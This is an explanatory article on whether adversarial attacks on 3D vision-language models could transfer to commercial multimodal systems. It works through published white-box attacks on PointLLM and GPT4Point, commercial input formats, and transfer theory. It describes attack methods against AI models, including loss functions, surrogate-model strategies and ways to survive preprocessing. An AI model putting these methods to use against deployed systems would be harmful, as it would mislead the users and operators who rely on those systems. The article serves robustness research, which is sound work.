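# Transferability of adversarial attacks across commercial multimodal 3D models

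## What is a transfer attack, and how does 3D data reach a commercial model?

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model misinterpret it. The best-known examples are photographs with faint noise added, such as a picture that a person still sees as a dog but a model labels "toaster". 3D data can be altered too. Moving some of the points in a scan of a chair by a small distance may cause a model to describe it as a vase.

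An attacker who has a copy of a model can calculate which shift does the most damage. This is impossible with a commercial model, because the company keeps the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) on its own servers and customers see only the answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead builds the altered input on a model that anyone can download, called the surrogate model, and then tries it on the closed model, called the victim model. The attack transfers when an input that misleads the surrogate also misleads the victim.

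The models at issue are 3D vision-language models (3D VLMs), which take 3D data and text and answer in text. Liu and Cheung's *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) presents what they believe is the first systematic study of attacks on these models. It covers two open models whose weights they had in full. They name restricted access to proprietary models as a limitation and leave black-box and transfer attacks to later research. A search of preprints from October 2025 to October 2026 found no test of adversarial point clouds (unordered sets of points in space, each with three coordinates and sometimes a colour) on a commercial model that reads point clouds natively. The search may have missed something, and a company could have run such a test without publishing it. For now, the evidence on commercial models has to come from related experiments,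 and how relevant each one is depends largely on how the 3D data gets into the model.

### Weights, answers, or neither

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write down the attacker's problem for a model $M$ that takes an image $x$ and a text prompt $t$. Leaving the prompt alone, the attacker looks for an altered image $x^{adv}$ such that

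$$M(x^{adv}, t) \neq M(x, t) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The left inequality requires the model's answer to be different, and the right one limits the change to the input. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attack may make, and $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change. With $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so one pixel may change a lot if the others stay the same.

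Counting any "different answer" as a success is too generous for a model that writes free text. If a model called the clean image "a wooden chair" and the altered one "a chair made of wood", the formula would count that as a success. Experimenters therefore need a rule for telling wrong answers from reworded ones. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a specific one chosen in advance, such as "vase", and is generally harder.

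How the attacker goes about finding $x^{adv}$ depends on access.

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute a gradient, which gives, for every pixel or coordinate, the direction in which a small change helps the attack and how much it helps. The attacker changes the input slightly in those directions, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. An attack that uses the target model's weights and gradients is called a white-box attack.

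An attacker who sees only the model's answers has no gradient to follow, but can still submit an input, read the reply, adjust the input and submit it again. This method, called a query attack, needs a new request for each attempt, and the provider can in principle notice a long run of nearly identical inputs.

With neither, the attacker gets no feedback from the victim while building the input. The attacker makes every adjustment on the surrogate and sends the victim only the finished input. This is a pure transfer attack. It requires the least from the attacker but also gives the least control, because the two models may not share a weakness.

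Black-box attacks include both query attacks and transfer attacks. Jiang and colleagues group them the same way, dividing the literature into full and restricted access and placing both surrogate models and queries under restricted access. They also mention grey-box assumptions, where the attacker has partial knowledge. A plausible example is a product whose maker keeps the weights secret but has said which open encoder it uses. The encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or point cloud into the numerical features the language model reads. A copy of that encoder should make a better surrogate than one chosen at random. An attacker can also combine transfer and query attacks by building an input on a surrogate and then improving it with a few queries.

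Jiang and colleagues describe a transfer attack that built adversarial images on CLIP and BLIP, two open models that relate pictures to text, and transferred them to the vision-language models MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. Their survey is organised around images, video, audio and speech, with no heading for 3D data, which suggests there was little 3D work to survey in March 2025.

### Three routes into a language model

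A language model works on a sequence of vectors. Words are easy to convert into vectors, but 3D shapes need extra processing, and there are three common ways to do it.

One route is a point encoder, which reads the point cloud directly. PointLLM and GPT4Point, the two open models that Liu and Cheung attacked, both use an encoder called Point-BERT. It turns a cloud of 8,192 coloured points into features, a connecting module converts those features into vectors the language model accepts, and the language model (Vicuna in PointLLM, OPT in GPT4Point) writes the answer. Developers train such a system in two stages, first aligning the visual features with text and then tuning the whole system to follow instructions. The chain is differentiable from the raw points to the probabilities of the output words, so an attacker with the weights can compute how moving a single point changes the probability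 of the word "chair", and can do this for all 24,576 coordinates at once.

Liu and Cheung point out that models for whole scenes, such as a furnished room, typically depend on a separately trained segmentation network and on features computed in advance. The gradient stops at those steps, so the model's weights alone are not enough for an attacker to work out how to move the raw points.

3D-LLM, an earlier system, instead projects 3D data into 2D images from multiple viewpoints and gives the language model features extracted from those images. An attacker who moves points therefore affects the model only to the extent that the change appears in the images. A dent that no view captures should leave the image features unchanged.

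In the last and simplest route, someone photographs the object, or renders it (computes a picture of the shape from a chosen camera position), and gives the picture or a short video to a general model such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The model never receives the geometry, so it has to infer it from the images. This exposes it to the weaknesses that Liu and Cheung list for 2D models that attempt 3D reasoning: depth is ambiguous, parts of the object hide other parts, and the answer can depend on the viewpoint.

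The image route gives an attacker more options, which include altering the shape before rendering it, choosing an awkward camera position, or changing only the pixels of the rendered image. It also rules out the simplest transfer experiment, because an image-only model cannot accept a point cloud tuned against PointLLM. Someone has to render the point cloud first, and there is no strong reason to expect that shifts chosen to cause errors in Point-BERT will produce pixel changes that cause errors in an image encoder. A failed attack would then be hard to interpret, because the target model might be robust or the rendering might have removed the attack's effect.

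### What commercial models accept

Commercial providers document which of these routes their models support, some more firmly than others.

The clearest case is OpenAI, whose *File inputs* lists every file type its API accepts (the API is the interface through which software sends requests to the model). The list includes PDFs, spreadsheets, word-processor documents, presentations, and many text and code formats, but no point-cloud, mesh or medical-volume formats. A mesh describes a surface as joined polygons, and a medical volume is a stack of slices from a scanner. The API accepts images separately.

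A user can still save a point cloud's coordinates as a text file or spreadsheet, but the model would then read the digits as text instead of processing them with a point encoder. OpenAI also parses at most the first 1,000 rows of a spreadsheet and adds a model-written summary, so a cloud of 8,192 points, stored one per row, would lose just over seven eighths of them. An attack on coordinates written as text is conceivable, but it would have little in common with the attacks on PointLLM. A model with a code tool might also open a mesh file and render it without being asked, and the data would then reach the model by the image route, after an extra, unpredictable step.

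Anthropic's *Vision* guide lists four image formats for Claude and does not mention point clouds or meshes. This does not rule out support for 3D formats, but the guide is detailed enough that it would probably mention one if Claude accepted it. It even specifies that Claude uses only the first frame of an animated image, so a spinning GIF of an object reaches Claude as a single still view.

Google lists text, JSON, PDF, image and video types for files that Gemini fetches from a web address, but no 3D types. Google says this list is initial guidance, is not comprehensive, and varies with the model version, so the absence of 3D types is weaker evidence than it is for OpenAI. Google DeepMind (2026) says Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, strengthens Gemini's spatial and physical reasoning, and gives its inputs as text, images, video and audio. This is stronger evidence than the file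 list, because a robotics model would be a natural candidate to accept point clouds if any general-purpose model from a large provider did.

Meta, in *Image understanding*, describes the same basic arrangement for its own API, with images alongside a text prompt.

| Provider | Still images | Most images per API request | Video | Point clouds and meshes | CT or MRI scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
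| OpenAI | PNG, JPEG, WEBP, non-animated GIF | 1,500 | No video type on the API's file list | Absent from a full list | "Not suitable" for CT |
| Anthropic | JPEG, PNG, WebP, GIF (first frame) | 600, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token context | Animations unsupported | No mention | Not designed for complex scans |
| Google | PNG, JPEG, WEBP, HEIC, HEIF | 3,600 | Nine formats by web address | Absent from a list that Google calls incomplete | No mention in the input guides |

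ChatGPT, the consumer product, differs a little from the API. It accepts video attachments, but OpenAI warns that it may analyse them with tools and may not look at the whole video. A turntable video of an object may therefore reach the model as a few frames that the user did not choose.

The image limits would let a user send a whole medical scan as several hundred exported slices, but both OpenAI and Anthropic advise against relying on the result. A wrong answer about a CT series would therefore provide little evidence about adversarial robustness, since the providers don't vouch for the model's answers even on unaltered scans.

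Providers may resize a picture before the model sees it, which blends neighbouring pixels and can weaken a perturbation that depends on exact values. A render of 3840 × 2160 pixels reaches the newer Claude models at 2576 × 1449. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, reduces a 2048 × 2048 picture to 1600 × 1600 at its "high" detail setting but doesn't resize it at the default setting. Resizing is not much of an obstacle to a careful attacker, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish their sizing rules and anyone can prepare a picture that already fits. Neither company passes image metadata to the model, so a depth map or camera position stored there never reaches it. The models also accept many pictures at once, so a user can show an object from twenty sides, and an attack that works from one camera angle may fail when the model also sees the other nineteen views.

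These findings apply only to four large general providers. Firms that sell software for radiology, surveying or warehouse robots may well offer models that take volumes or point clouds directly, and those models would be the natural choice for a direct test of point-cloud transfer. For GPT, Claude and Gemini as documented, testing 3D transfer in practice means testing whether attacks transfer through pictures of 3D things.

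### Counting successes and measuring distortion

The usual score for an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial inputs that produce the result the attacker wanted. For classification, Liu and Cheung count a targeted attack as successful when the model names exactly the target category, and an untargeted attack as successful when it names any category other than the true one. Because the models answer in free text, Liu and Cheung use GPT-4 as an LLM judge to score whether an answer is right or matches the target. It compares two descriptions and decides whether they refer to the same kind of object, ignoring colour, material and size, so a spiral staircase and light-brown wooden stairs count as the same.

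The ASR depends on which objects are counted. Suppose a model names 60 of 100 clean objects correctly. After an attacker alters all 100, the model still gets 30 of those 60 right and the other 40 wrong. Counting every wrong answer gives an ASR of 70%, while counting only the objects the model originally got right gives 30 out of 60, or 50%. Under the first method, an attacker who changed nothing would have an ASR of 40%. For their main classification results, Liu and Cheung discard the objects that the model misnames before the attack, which is the sounder choice. This matters even more for commercial models shown pictures of objects, because OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their models can misread rotated images even without an attack.

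The attack success rate (ASR) on the victim model is what matters in a transfer experiment. A high ASR on the surrogate shows only that the attack works on a model whose weights the attacker had, which is expected.

An ASR also means little without the size of the change that bought it. For images, subtracting one picture from the other is enough, as in the formula for the budget above. Point clouds resist this. The points have no fixed order, and an attacker may add or delete some, so there may be no telling which point to subtract from which. Two distances between sets get around the problem. The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point of one cloud to the nearest point of the other:

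$$d(P, Q) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \min_{q \in Q} \|p - q\|.$$

The Hausdorff distance is the largest nearest-point distance between the two clouds, taken over the points of both.

The clouds {(0,0,0), (1,0,0)} and {(0,0,0), (1,0.1,0)} share the point at the origin, so its nearest-point distance is 0. The other point has moved by 0.1, and its nearest neighbour is its own new position, so its distance is 0.1. The average nearest-point distance is therefore (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 in either direction, and the Hausdorff distance is 0.1.

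Papers define the Chamfer distance differently. Some square each distance before averaging, which turns the 0.05 for the two clouds above into 0.005. Some add the two directions, which turns it into 0.1, and doing both gives 0.01. Liu and Cheung describe their reported metric as an average closest-point distance, but the Chamfer term in their attack's loss function squares the distances and adds both directions, so the same two clouds would score 0.05 on the first and 0.01 on the second. A reader who compares Chamfer figures across papers without checking the formulas may be comparing different quantities. The scale of the cloud also matters, since 0.05 is a large shift for an object one unit wide but a trivial one for a street scan measured in metres.

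When an attacker adds points, the average distance to the nearest point depends on which cloud it is measured from. Suppose the attacker adds a stray point at (0,3,0) to the cloud {(0,0,0), (1,0,0)}. Every original point is still in the altered cloud, so the average from the original cloud to the altered one is 0. In the other direction, the three distances are 0, 0 and 3, and the average is 1. The Hausdorff distance is 3, which is the stray point's full distance from the original cloud.

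The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances also have opposite weaknesses. In a cloud of 8,192 points, moving one point by 0.1 adds at most about 0.00001 to the average, so the Chamfer distance barely changes even though any viewer would spot the spike. The Hausdorff distance does reflect the spike, but it would be the same if every point had moved by 0.1, so it makes sense to report both. Neither accounts for colour when computed on coordinates alone, and neither limits how much a picture of the object can change. Rotating a chair, for example, leaves both distances at zero in the chair's own coordinates but can completely change the image that Claude or Gemini receives.

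## What does a white-box attack on a 3D language model assume?

Liu and Cheung had the weights of both models they attacked, PointLLM and GPT4Point, so their experiments show what an attacker can do with full access. The experiments can also be used to identify what such an attacker relies on and which of those things a closed service takes away.

Their attack looks for point shifts $\delta$ that solve

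$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta;\, c_{in}),\, c\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{dis}(x,\, x+\delta).$$

Here $x$ is the clean point cloud, $c_{in}$ is the text prompt, and $p_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The reference text $c$ is the true description in an untargeted attack and the attacker's chosen description in a targeted one. The first term, the adversarial loss, falls as the model's answer moves towards the attacker's goal. The second term grows with the shape's distortion, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distortion is penalized.

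This is looser than a fixed perturbation budget, because a large shift is acceptable if it lowers the adversarial loss enough to outweigh the added distortion. Two objects can therefore have very different distortions.

### How a point cloud becomes features

The Point-BERT encoder in both models first cuts the cloud into small patches. *Masked Clustering Prediction for Unsupervised Point Cloud Pre-training* (2025) describes the steps. Farthest point sampling picks the patch centres one at a time, each as far as possible from those already picked, which spreads them over the object. Each centre and its nearest neighbours form a patch, which a small network turns into a vector. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then processes all the vectors together. In *Point-BERT*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2021) trained the original encoder to predict hidden patches from the rest.

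PointLLM (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a Point-BERT encoder pre-trained with ULIP-2, a method that pulls the features of a point cloud towards those of pictures and captions of the same object. The encoder turns each cloud into 513 features of 384 numbers each, and a three-layer network connects it to the language model.

GPT4Point's encoder had similar pre-training, but its connector is different. *GPT4Point* (2023) describes a Q-Former, a small transformer that uses 32 learned queries to extract information for the language model from the encoder's features.

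### The vision attack and the caption attack

Liu and Cheung use two versions of the adversarial loss, which they apply at different points in the model.

The vision attack works on the features that come out of the encoder and connector, written $f(x)$. In the untargeted version, the attacker minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and the altered features:

$$\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+\delta)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x+\delta)\|}.$$

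Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering it makes the altered chair's features less like the original chair's, without specifying what the model should then call the object. The targeted version needs a second point cloud, $x_{tar}$, such as a vase. The attacker minimises one minus the similarity between the vase's features and the altered chair's, so that the language model receives features close to the vase's.

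An untargeted vision attack needs a small random shift to the clean cloud before it can start. At $\delta = 0$ the two sets of features are identical, so their similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. The attack in *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024), from which Liu and Cheung took their smoothing method, begins with random shifts.

The caption attack works on the words that come out at the other end. A language model gives a probability to each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), and the log-probability of a whole caption is the sum over its tokens:

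$$\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p\big(c^{(l)} \mid c^{(<l)},\, x+\delta,\, c_{in}\big).$$

An untargeted caption attack minimises this sum for the true caption, and a targeted one maximises it for the caption the attacker wants. Both need the gradient to pass back from the words through the entire language model, the connector and the encoder to the points. A vision attack computes its loss from the features, so it doesn't use the language model.

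The untargeted caption loss does not distinguish words that affect whether the attack succeeds from words that don't. Suppose the model gives the three words of "a wooden chair" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, so the caption has a probability of 0.16. Cutting the probability of "wooden" to 0.04 or that of "chair" to 0.08 lowers the caption's probability to 0.016, so the loss is the same in both cases. But the judge that scores the attack ignores material, so only the change to "chair" can count as a success. The sum of log-probabilities also has no lower bound, so the search can keep improving the loss by making one unimportant word ever less likely.

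### Keeping the shape plausible

Moving each point separately tends to leave stray points and rough surfaces, which people notice easily. Liu and Cheung follow Lou and colleagues in moving whole regions and choosing ones where a change is hard to see.

To choose the centres of the deformation, Lou and colleagues first score every point by summing its importance to the correct classification and the variation in curvature around it. The curvature term rests on the idea that people can tell when a smooth surface has been dented but have no firm expectation of how a crumpled one should look. Lou and colleagues then divide the cloud into regions, take the highest-scoring point in each as a candidate, and keep the best candidates as centres.

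The attacker then shifts the centres, and the other points follow. If centre $\tilde{p}_i$ moves by $\delta_i$, point $p_j$ moves to

$$p'_j = p_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad w_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\tilde{p}_i - p_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where the weights for each point add up to 1 and $\sigma_i$ sets how far a centre's influence reaches. Take two centres with the same $\sigma$, a distance of $2\sigma$ apart, and move only the first, by 0.1. The original point at the first centre moves by 0.088, a point halfway between them moves by 0.05, and the point at the second centre moves by 0.012. The result is a gentle slope instead of a spike.

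The distortion penalty $\mathcal{L}_{dis}$ has three parts. The first grows as the shifts get larger and the kernels get narrower, which discourages sharp bumps. The second ties each kernel's width to the local curvature, so that narrow deformations end up on complicated surfaces and wide ones on smooth surfaces. The third is the Chamfer distance, but Liu and Cheung give it a weight of 0.001, against 1 for each of the others. A Chamfer value of 0.01 would add only 0.00001 to the penalty. The Chamfer distances they report are therefore mostly a by-product of the other two terms, since the third term did almost nothing to keep them low.

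### How often the attacks succeed

Liu and Cheung tested the 7-billion-parameter PointLLM and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT4Point on ModelNet40, which has 2,468 test objects in 40 categories, and on 3,000 captioned objects from Objaverse, a large and varied collection of 3D models. For each targeted attack, they randomly picked a target object and caption from a different category.

For their main classification results, they tuned $\lambda$, the penalty on distortion, separately for every object. After each round of 100 optimisation steps, they raised $\lambda$ if the attack had succeeded and lowered it if it had failed, each time to the midpoint of the current bounds. They ran ten rounds, or 1,000 gradient steps, per object. The published pseudocode returns the result of the tenth round, even if that round failed and an earlier one succeeded. Unless the actual code keeps the last success,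 the reported success rates may be slightly too low.

The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Attack | ModelNet40, untargeted | ModelNet40, targeted | Objaverse, untargeted | Objaverse, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM-7B | Vision | 85.4 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 15.5 |
| PointLLM-7B | Caption | 82.6 | 12.1 | 69.7 | 13.4 |
| GPT4Point-2.7B | Vision | 92.9 | 17.9 | 93.7 | 20.0 |
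| GPT4Point-2.7B | Caption | 91.7 | 17.1 | 78.2 | 20.8 |

These rates cover only the objects that a model named correctly before the attack. For PointLLM-7B, that was probably about half of the objects, since Xu and colleagues measured its accuracy on clean objects at 51 to 55%.

Untargeted attacks succeed 69.7 to 93.7% of the time. Targeted attacks succeed only 12.1 to 20.8% of the time, and they distort the object more. For the vision attack on PointLLM with ModelNet40, targeting raised the Chamfer distance from 0.0181 to 0.0654 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.0605 to 0.2249. If the object is two units wide, a common scale for such data, a distance of 0.2249 is about a ninth of its width. Liu and Cheung acknowledge that the distortion in their targeted examples is easier to see.

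The targeted attacks still push answers toward the target. A wrong answer chosen uniformly at random from the other 39 ModelNet40 categories would match the target about 2.6% of the time.

The vision and caption attacks do about equally well on ModelNet40, but on Objaverse the untargeted caption attack falls behind by 21.7 points for PointLLM and 15.5 for GPT4Point. This may be partly because the caption attacks distorted the Objaverse shapes less on average, by both Chamfer distance and curvature. They may also waste effort on words like "wooden", since Objaverse captions are full of colours and materials, while a ModelNet40 label is just a category. Liu and Cheung do not test either explanation.

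### Damage per unit of distortion

A caption can be partly right, so for captioning Liu and Cheung use a score instead of a success rate. GPT-4 compares the model's caption with a reference and gives 0 to 100 points according to how many of the reference's details appear in it. They then divide the change in score by the distortion:

$$\Gamma = \left|\frac{\Delta \mathrm{AGS}}{\Delta \mathrm{CSD}}\right|.$$

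AGS is the average GPT score, and CSD is the curvature standard deviation, which measures how uneven the surface has become. For the untargeted vision attack on PointLLM, the score fell from 46.6 to 26.4 at a CSD of 2.41, so

$$\Gamma = \frac{46.6 - 26.4}{2.41} = 8.38.$$

GPT4Point's score fell from 48.4 to 9.9 at a CSD of 1.93, a drop of 19.95 points per unit of CSD. By this measure, the same amount of surface distortion lowered GPT4Point's score more than twice as much.

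The ratio $\Gamma$ is a rough measure because the score cannot fall below 0, while the distortion can keep growing. Suppose an attacker doubled the distortion of the GPT4Point clouds to 3.86 and brought the score down to 0. The attack would do more harm, yet $\Gamma$ would drop to 48.4 / 3.86, or about 12.5. A comparison of two models by $\Gamma$ therefore depends on how much the attacker distorted each model's inputs.

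In this case the ranking doesn't depend on the ratio, because GPT4Point lost more points than PointLLM with less distortion on all three measures (curvature, Chamfer and Hausdorff). It was also the weaker model in classification when Liu and Cheung compared the two at equal curvature distortion. The experiments don't identify the cause, since the models differ in their connector, language model, size and training.

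Targeted captioning was harder here too. A caption of the clean object already scores about 4 points against a randomly chosen target caption, since two descriptions may share a colour or material by chance. The vision attack raised PointLLM's score from 4.0 to 7.1. The caption attack on GPT4Point did best, raising the score from 4.2 to 27.7, but the model still reproduced only a little over a quarter of the target's details. The vision attack on the same model reached 17.5, with less distortion. The caption attack probably scored higher because it optimises directly for the target caption, which the score is based on.

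### Why targeted attacks usually fail

Liu and Cheung looked for the obstacle to the targeted caption attack by testing four versions, each giving the attacker more freedom. In the first, the attacker may move only the selected regions and must smooth the movement. The second drops the smoothing, and the third drops every constraint on the points. In the fourth, the attacker leaves the points unchanged and alters the encoder's output features directly, which no real attacker could do by supplying a point cloud. The table gives the targeted success rates in per cent.

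| Model and dataset | Selected regions, smoothed | Selected regions only | Points, no constraint | Encoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, ModelNet40 | 8.2 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 48.9 |
| PointLLM, Objaverse | 9.4 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 76.9 |
| GPT4Point, ModelNet40 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 67.6 |
| GPT4Point, Objaverse | 14.9 | 21.7 | 23.9 | 84.5 |

Restricting the attack to selected regions lowers its success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. Smoothing eliminates about half of the successful attacks on PointLLM and between a third and a half of those on GPT4Point, which suggests that a targeted attack depends on neighbouring points moving in different directions. Bypassing the encoder has the largest effect, raising the targeted success rate against PointLLM on Objaverse from 20.4% to 76.9%.

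Liu and Cheung conclude that the encoder's feature space is "irregular and non-smooth", so that moving points rarely produces the features the attacker needs. The jump shows that the language model isn't the main obstacle, because an attacker who can change the features freely can usually make it produce the target caption. It is weaker evidence that the feature space is irregular.

An attack on PointLLM's features can change 513 × 384 = 196,992 numbers, while an attack on the point cloud can change 24,576 coordinates. An attacker who edits features directly can also choose values that no point cloud would produce. Even a perfectly smooth encoder could show the same gap if it could not output the features that lead to the target caption.

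I don't think that can be the whole story, though.

With no constraint on the points, the attacker could move all 8,192 of them onto the surface of the target object. The copy would also match the target's colour, because Xu and colleagues make every ModelNet40 point black. PointLLM names about half of clean ModelNet40 objects correctly, so copying the target should succeed about half the time. The gradient search succeeded 16.0% of the time, so it missed point clouds that would have worked.

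So the difficulty lies at least partly in searching through the encoder, and the way Point-BERT divides the point cloud into patches could be one cause. For example, if three points lie on a line at −0.99, 0 and 1, and farthest point sampling picks two centres starting from 0, the second centre is the point at 1. If the left-hand point moves to −1.01, it becomes the second centre instead, so a shift of 0.02 moves a patch to the opposite end of the line. The gradient does not capture this jump because it describes only what happens while the choice of patches stays the same. Lou and colleagues had a related problem with resampling, which includes farthest point sampling, and treated the resampling step as non-differentiable.

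The search could also fail on a smooth encoder. Turning a chair into a car takes thousands of coordinated movements, and the shapes along the way may resemble neither object, so a search that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck. The ablation supports the claim that the encoder is hard to search with gradients, but it does not measure smoothness. A more direct test would move the points gradually from one object to another and record how abruptly the features change, or repeat the attack with the patches held fixed.

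Liu and Cheung also contrast their results with those on 2D models, where targeted attacks are often highly effective. That comparison relies on other researchers' experiments, which used different models, budgets and scoring, so it is weaker evidence about 3D encoders than the ablation.

### What the attacker needs, and what a closed service removes

The two attacks don't have identical requirements.

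| Requirement | Vision attack | Caption attack | On a closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Encoder and connector | Whole model | Unavailable |
| Unbroken gradient from the points | To the features | To the output words | Unavailable |
| Preprocessing, such as point count and scaling | Yes | Yes | Known only if the provider publishes it |
| Exact text prompt | No | Yes | The user's part is known, but hidden instructions are not |
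| Reference | Target point cloud, if targeted | True or target caption | Still available |
| Control over individual points | Yes | Yes | Only if the service accepts point clouds |

The first two rows are decisive, because an attacker who lacks either has to turn to a surrogate model or to the victim's answers.

However, an attacker may still have access to part of a closed model. Xu and colleagues froze PointLLM's encoder in both training stages, so the finished model contains the original pre-trained encoder. If a company built a product the same way on a public encoder, an attacker could download that exact encoder. The company's connector would still be private, so the attacker would have to target the encoder's raw output instead of the connector's output, which Liu and Cheung used.

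Knowing the preprocessing seems to be a weaker requirement. Liu and Cheung passed their finished adversarial clouds through three standard filters, which delete points or rebuild the cloud. The largest fall in untargeted success rate was 11.2 points, from 91.7% to 80.5%, for the caption attack on GPT4Point with ModelNet40. An attacker who had not planned for such a filter would have lost fairly little. This may not hold for a service that turns the cloud into pictures, because the encoder still received a point cloud after each of these filters.

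Control over individual points is more fragile. Lou and colleagues found that attacks weaken when the altered cloud becomes a physical object, and they trace most of the loss to stray points, to movements that leave the shape unchanged, and to rotations and similar transformations of the whole cloud. They resample the cloud before each step of the attack so that the search has to rely on changes to the shape. An attacker who expects a service to resample or render the cloud has a similar reason to do this. The smoothing ablation suggests that this would lower the success rate, since the targeted attacks lost a third to a half of their successes when neighbouring points had to move together.

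Only the caption attack depends on the prompt. PointLLM's input consists of a system prompt, the point features and the user's question, in that order, and the probability of each output word depends on all three. A commercial provider can put hidden instructions in the system prompt, in which case the attacker would be optimising the caption under the wrong prompt. The effect on single objects is unknown, but Liu and Cheung expect attacks on question-dependent scene models to overfit to the specific question. The vision attack doesn't have this problem in either of their models, because the features it targets come from the point cloud alone.

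A reference is the easiest thing for an attacker to get. Anyone can look at a chair and write "a wooden chair", or download a 3D object, such as a vase, to use as a target. The untargeted vision attack needs neither, because it uses the clean object's features as the reference.

Tuning $\lambda$ adds a requirement that isn't part of the loss, because Liu and Cheung tuned it by checking the victim's answer after each of the ten rounds. On a closed service those checks would be queries, and in a pure transfer attack the attacker has to choose a level of distortion without them.

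### The transfer test that is missing

PointLLM and GPT4Point would be convenient models for a first test of transfer. They take the same kind of input and use the same type of encoder, and Liu and Cheung had already made thousands of adversarial point clouds for each. Running the clouds made for one model through the other would have needed no gradients and little computing time. Neither the main text of their paper nor the supplement reports the result.

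A high success rate would have been encouraging for an attacker, but it would have shown little about transfer to commercial models. Two models with closely related encoders are about the most favourable case for transfer, and a commercial model that reads pictures shares much less with either of them. A low rate would have been more informative, because it would have suggested that even a similar encoder is not enough when the connector and the language model differ. The vision attack seems the better candidate for such a test, since it doesn't depend on the prompt or the surrogate's language model.

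Testing with the existing adversarial clouds might also underestimate transferability. Liu and Cheung increased the penalty on distortion after every success, which pushed each cloud towards the smallest change that still fooled the model it was made for. A change that barely fools one model may fail on another whose boundary between "chair" and "vase" lies slightly further away. Lou and colleagues include an adjustable margin in their loss, so the search continues until the wrong class leads the right one by a set amount. A fair transfer test would use such a margin, or a larger fixed distortion, and would report the attack's success rate on the second model at several levels of distortion.

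## Why can an input made against one model mislead another?

Two very simple models are enough to show what transfer depends on. Each has a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$. A positive score means "chair" and a negative one means "vase". The attacker knows the surrogate's weights, $w_s$, but not the victim's, $w_v$. The best available move is a step of length $\varepsilon$ directly against $w_s$, which changes the victim's score to

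$$w_v \cdot (x - \varepsilon w_s) = w_v \cdot x - \varepsilon \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and the victim gives the clean chair a score of 0.5. If the cosine is 0.6, the score falls to −0.1 and the victim classifies the chair as a vase. If the cosine is 0.3, the score falls only to 0.2 and the attack fails, even though the same step lowers the surrogate's score by 1. A step of 1.7 would succeed at this cosine, but it would distort the input more. If the cosine is negative, a longer step only moves the victim's score further towards "chair".

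Chance would not produce a cosine of even 0.3. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.005 for the 24,576 coordinates of a PointLLM input. When small perturbations transfer reliably between two models, the models must have something in common, and theories of transfer differ on what it is.

Real models are not linear, but over a small step they nearly are, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the resulting rise in the victim's loss:

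$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell} \cdot \nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\cos\theta.$$

Here $\hat{\ell}$ is the surrogate's loss, $\ell$ is the victim's, and $\theta$ is now the angle between their gradients. The length of the victim's gradient measures how sensitive the victim is to any attack, including a white-box one. The transferred attack causes a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the white-box damage.

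Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, training surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. When the surrogate's and victim's gradients were better aligned, the damage from the transferred attack came closer to that of a white-box attack. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors. However, the models were small (the neural networks for digits had two hidden layers of 50 units), and an attacker cannot measure alignment with a closed model because that requires the victim's gradient. Alignment also nearly restates the problem, since it means that two models react alike to small changes but doesn't explain why they do.

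### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that an input made against one model can mislead another because both models learn the same fragile patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A faint texture that goes with dogs in most photographs could be useful without being robust. Training still rewards a classifier for using it, and two classifiers trained on similar photographs would probably both pick it up.

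To test whether such features exist, they slightly altered each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new dataset looks full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new classifier trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. The visible objects had almost no connection with the labels, so the classifier must have learned mostly from the alterations.

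The perturbations might also have carried a little visible information. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment controls for this by giving every image of a class the same wrong label, such as labelling every dog a cat. A classifier that relied on visible features would then call real dogs cats and do badly on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

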